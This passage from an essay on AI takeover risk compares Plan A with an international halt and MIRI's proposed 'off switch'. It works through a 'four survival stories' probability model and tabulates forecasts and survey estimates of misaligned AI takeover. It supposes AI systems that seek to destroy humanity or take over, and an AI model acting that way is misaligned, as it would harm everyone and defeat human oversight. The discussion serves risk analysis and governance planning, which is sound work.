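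One of the plan's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. He mainly worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI. The commenter replied that spies would probably find the project and that its chips would wear out after about five years. He also thinks a long pause would allow the world to become more democratic and peaceful, as Europe has since 1926. But the first two decades of that period included the Second World War, so an agreement could break down for years even if the long-term trend were favourable.

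Other supporters would use the time to enhance human intelligence. The author answered that raising the whole population's intelligence by a large amount would take at least 30 years and probably much longer. He also shared tsvibt's worry about enhancing only a few people.

MIRI's governance researchers favour stopping more firmly. They compare four futures: an international halt, a national AI project run by the United States, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and want governments to prepare for one by building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and evaluate frontier AI development and, if necessary, enforce restrictions on it. MIRI has also drafted an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and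 restrict some research. Unlike Plan A, it isn't designed to let AI advance to the level of the top human experts.

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how long an agreement between the United States and China would last. People can begin before settling either question, because both plans need governments to know where the chips are and to be able to check how they are being used. MIRI's researchers add that an off switch would also help with terrorism and international instability, so it could appeal to people who don't expect misaligned AI to take over.

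### Four ways to survive

Another way to estimate the danger is to list the ways in which humanity could survive and ask how likely each is to fail. The argument that AI will destroy humanity has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy us. Some philosophers describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of these premises is false:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
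- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The ban corresponds to a pause, good goals to alignment, and detection to interpretability combined with backup plans. Nobody can do much about the scientific barriers. All-or-nothing alignment research works only on the story about goals, while a mixed strategy works on all three stories that people can influence.

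The probability that all four stories fail is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. If each story had a 50% chance of coming true under that condition, the probability of destruction would be about 6%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 66%. Two people can therefore agree on the structure of the argument and still reach probabilities of destruction that differ by a factor of about ten.

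Suppose the four chances are 10%, 10%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the list. The probability of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 45%. Raising the chance of good goals from 30% to 40% lowers this by 6.5 points, while raising the chance of a ban from 10% to 20% lowers it by 5. When any one success is enough, the same improvement does the most good where success is already most likely, which is the reverse of the three-pillar model. But ten points may be much harder to gain in one place than another, so the result supports concentration only if the difficulty is similar.

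The conditions matter at least as much as the arithmetic. If a ban fails because countries are racing, developers will probably have less time for alignment and less patience with tests. A ban that only delays powerful AI isn't a complete survival story, because the other stories still have to work after it ends.

### Surveys and forecasts

These estimates come from a small group of people who have spent years thinking about AI takeover, and who probably chose the subject because they were worried. Surveys reach more people but ask broader questions. Globaia's page of risk figures cites the latest report from AI Impacts, which surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and got a figure of 10% for the risk from advanced AI, with no time frame.

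The 2,778 researchers who answered the previous round in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. That is some support for more safety research, but it doesn't help much in choosing between one full solution and a mixture, since both strategies include such research. Most respondents were also specialists in AI generally rather than in alignment.

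In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released.

The table puts the main figures together, expressed as risks:

| Who | Outcome | Condition or period | Risk |
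|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Ten years gained through international cooperation | 7% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Almost no safety effort | 75% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Plan A, attempted from early 2029 | 28% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Plan D, attempted from early 2029 | 75% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Total catastrophe | Plan A goes ahead | About 15% |
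| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Plan D | 90% |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Misaligned takeover | Plan D | 45% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | No date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. An AI takeover that left people alive would count in Lifland's estimates but not in the tournament's. The tournament's figures also allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, while Lifland's assume a plan that begins in 2029. Averaging Greenblatt's 7% with Lifland's 28% would give 17.5%, which wouldn't describe either person's plan.

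Combining the numbers within one source isn't much safer. Weighting Lifland's chances of avoiding takeover under Plans A to D by the middle of each plan's likelihood range gives an overall chance of about 39% if one of those plans happens. This mixes one person's view of the outcomes with five people's views of the likelihoods, and it leaves out Plan S. Greenblatt is also an author of both sets of plans, so agreement between them wouldn't be independent confirmation.

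The estimates have hardly been tested, and most never will be. If companies race, nobody will find out how Plan A would have gone, and even the plan people follow will produce only one outcome. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Kokotajlo's 90% risk under Plan D and Greenblatt's 45%. If companies race, that person's confidence in Greenblatt's figure should rise to about 85% if humanity avoids takeover, and their confidence in Kokotajlo's should rise to about 67% if it doesn't.

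Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. That is a good record for such an ambitious forecast, although the project was assessing its own work. This is a reason to take the project's dates seriously, but predicting how quickly AI improves is a different skill from predicting whether a treaty will hold or whether a system smarter than people will obey them.
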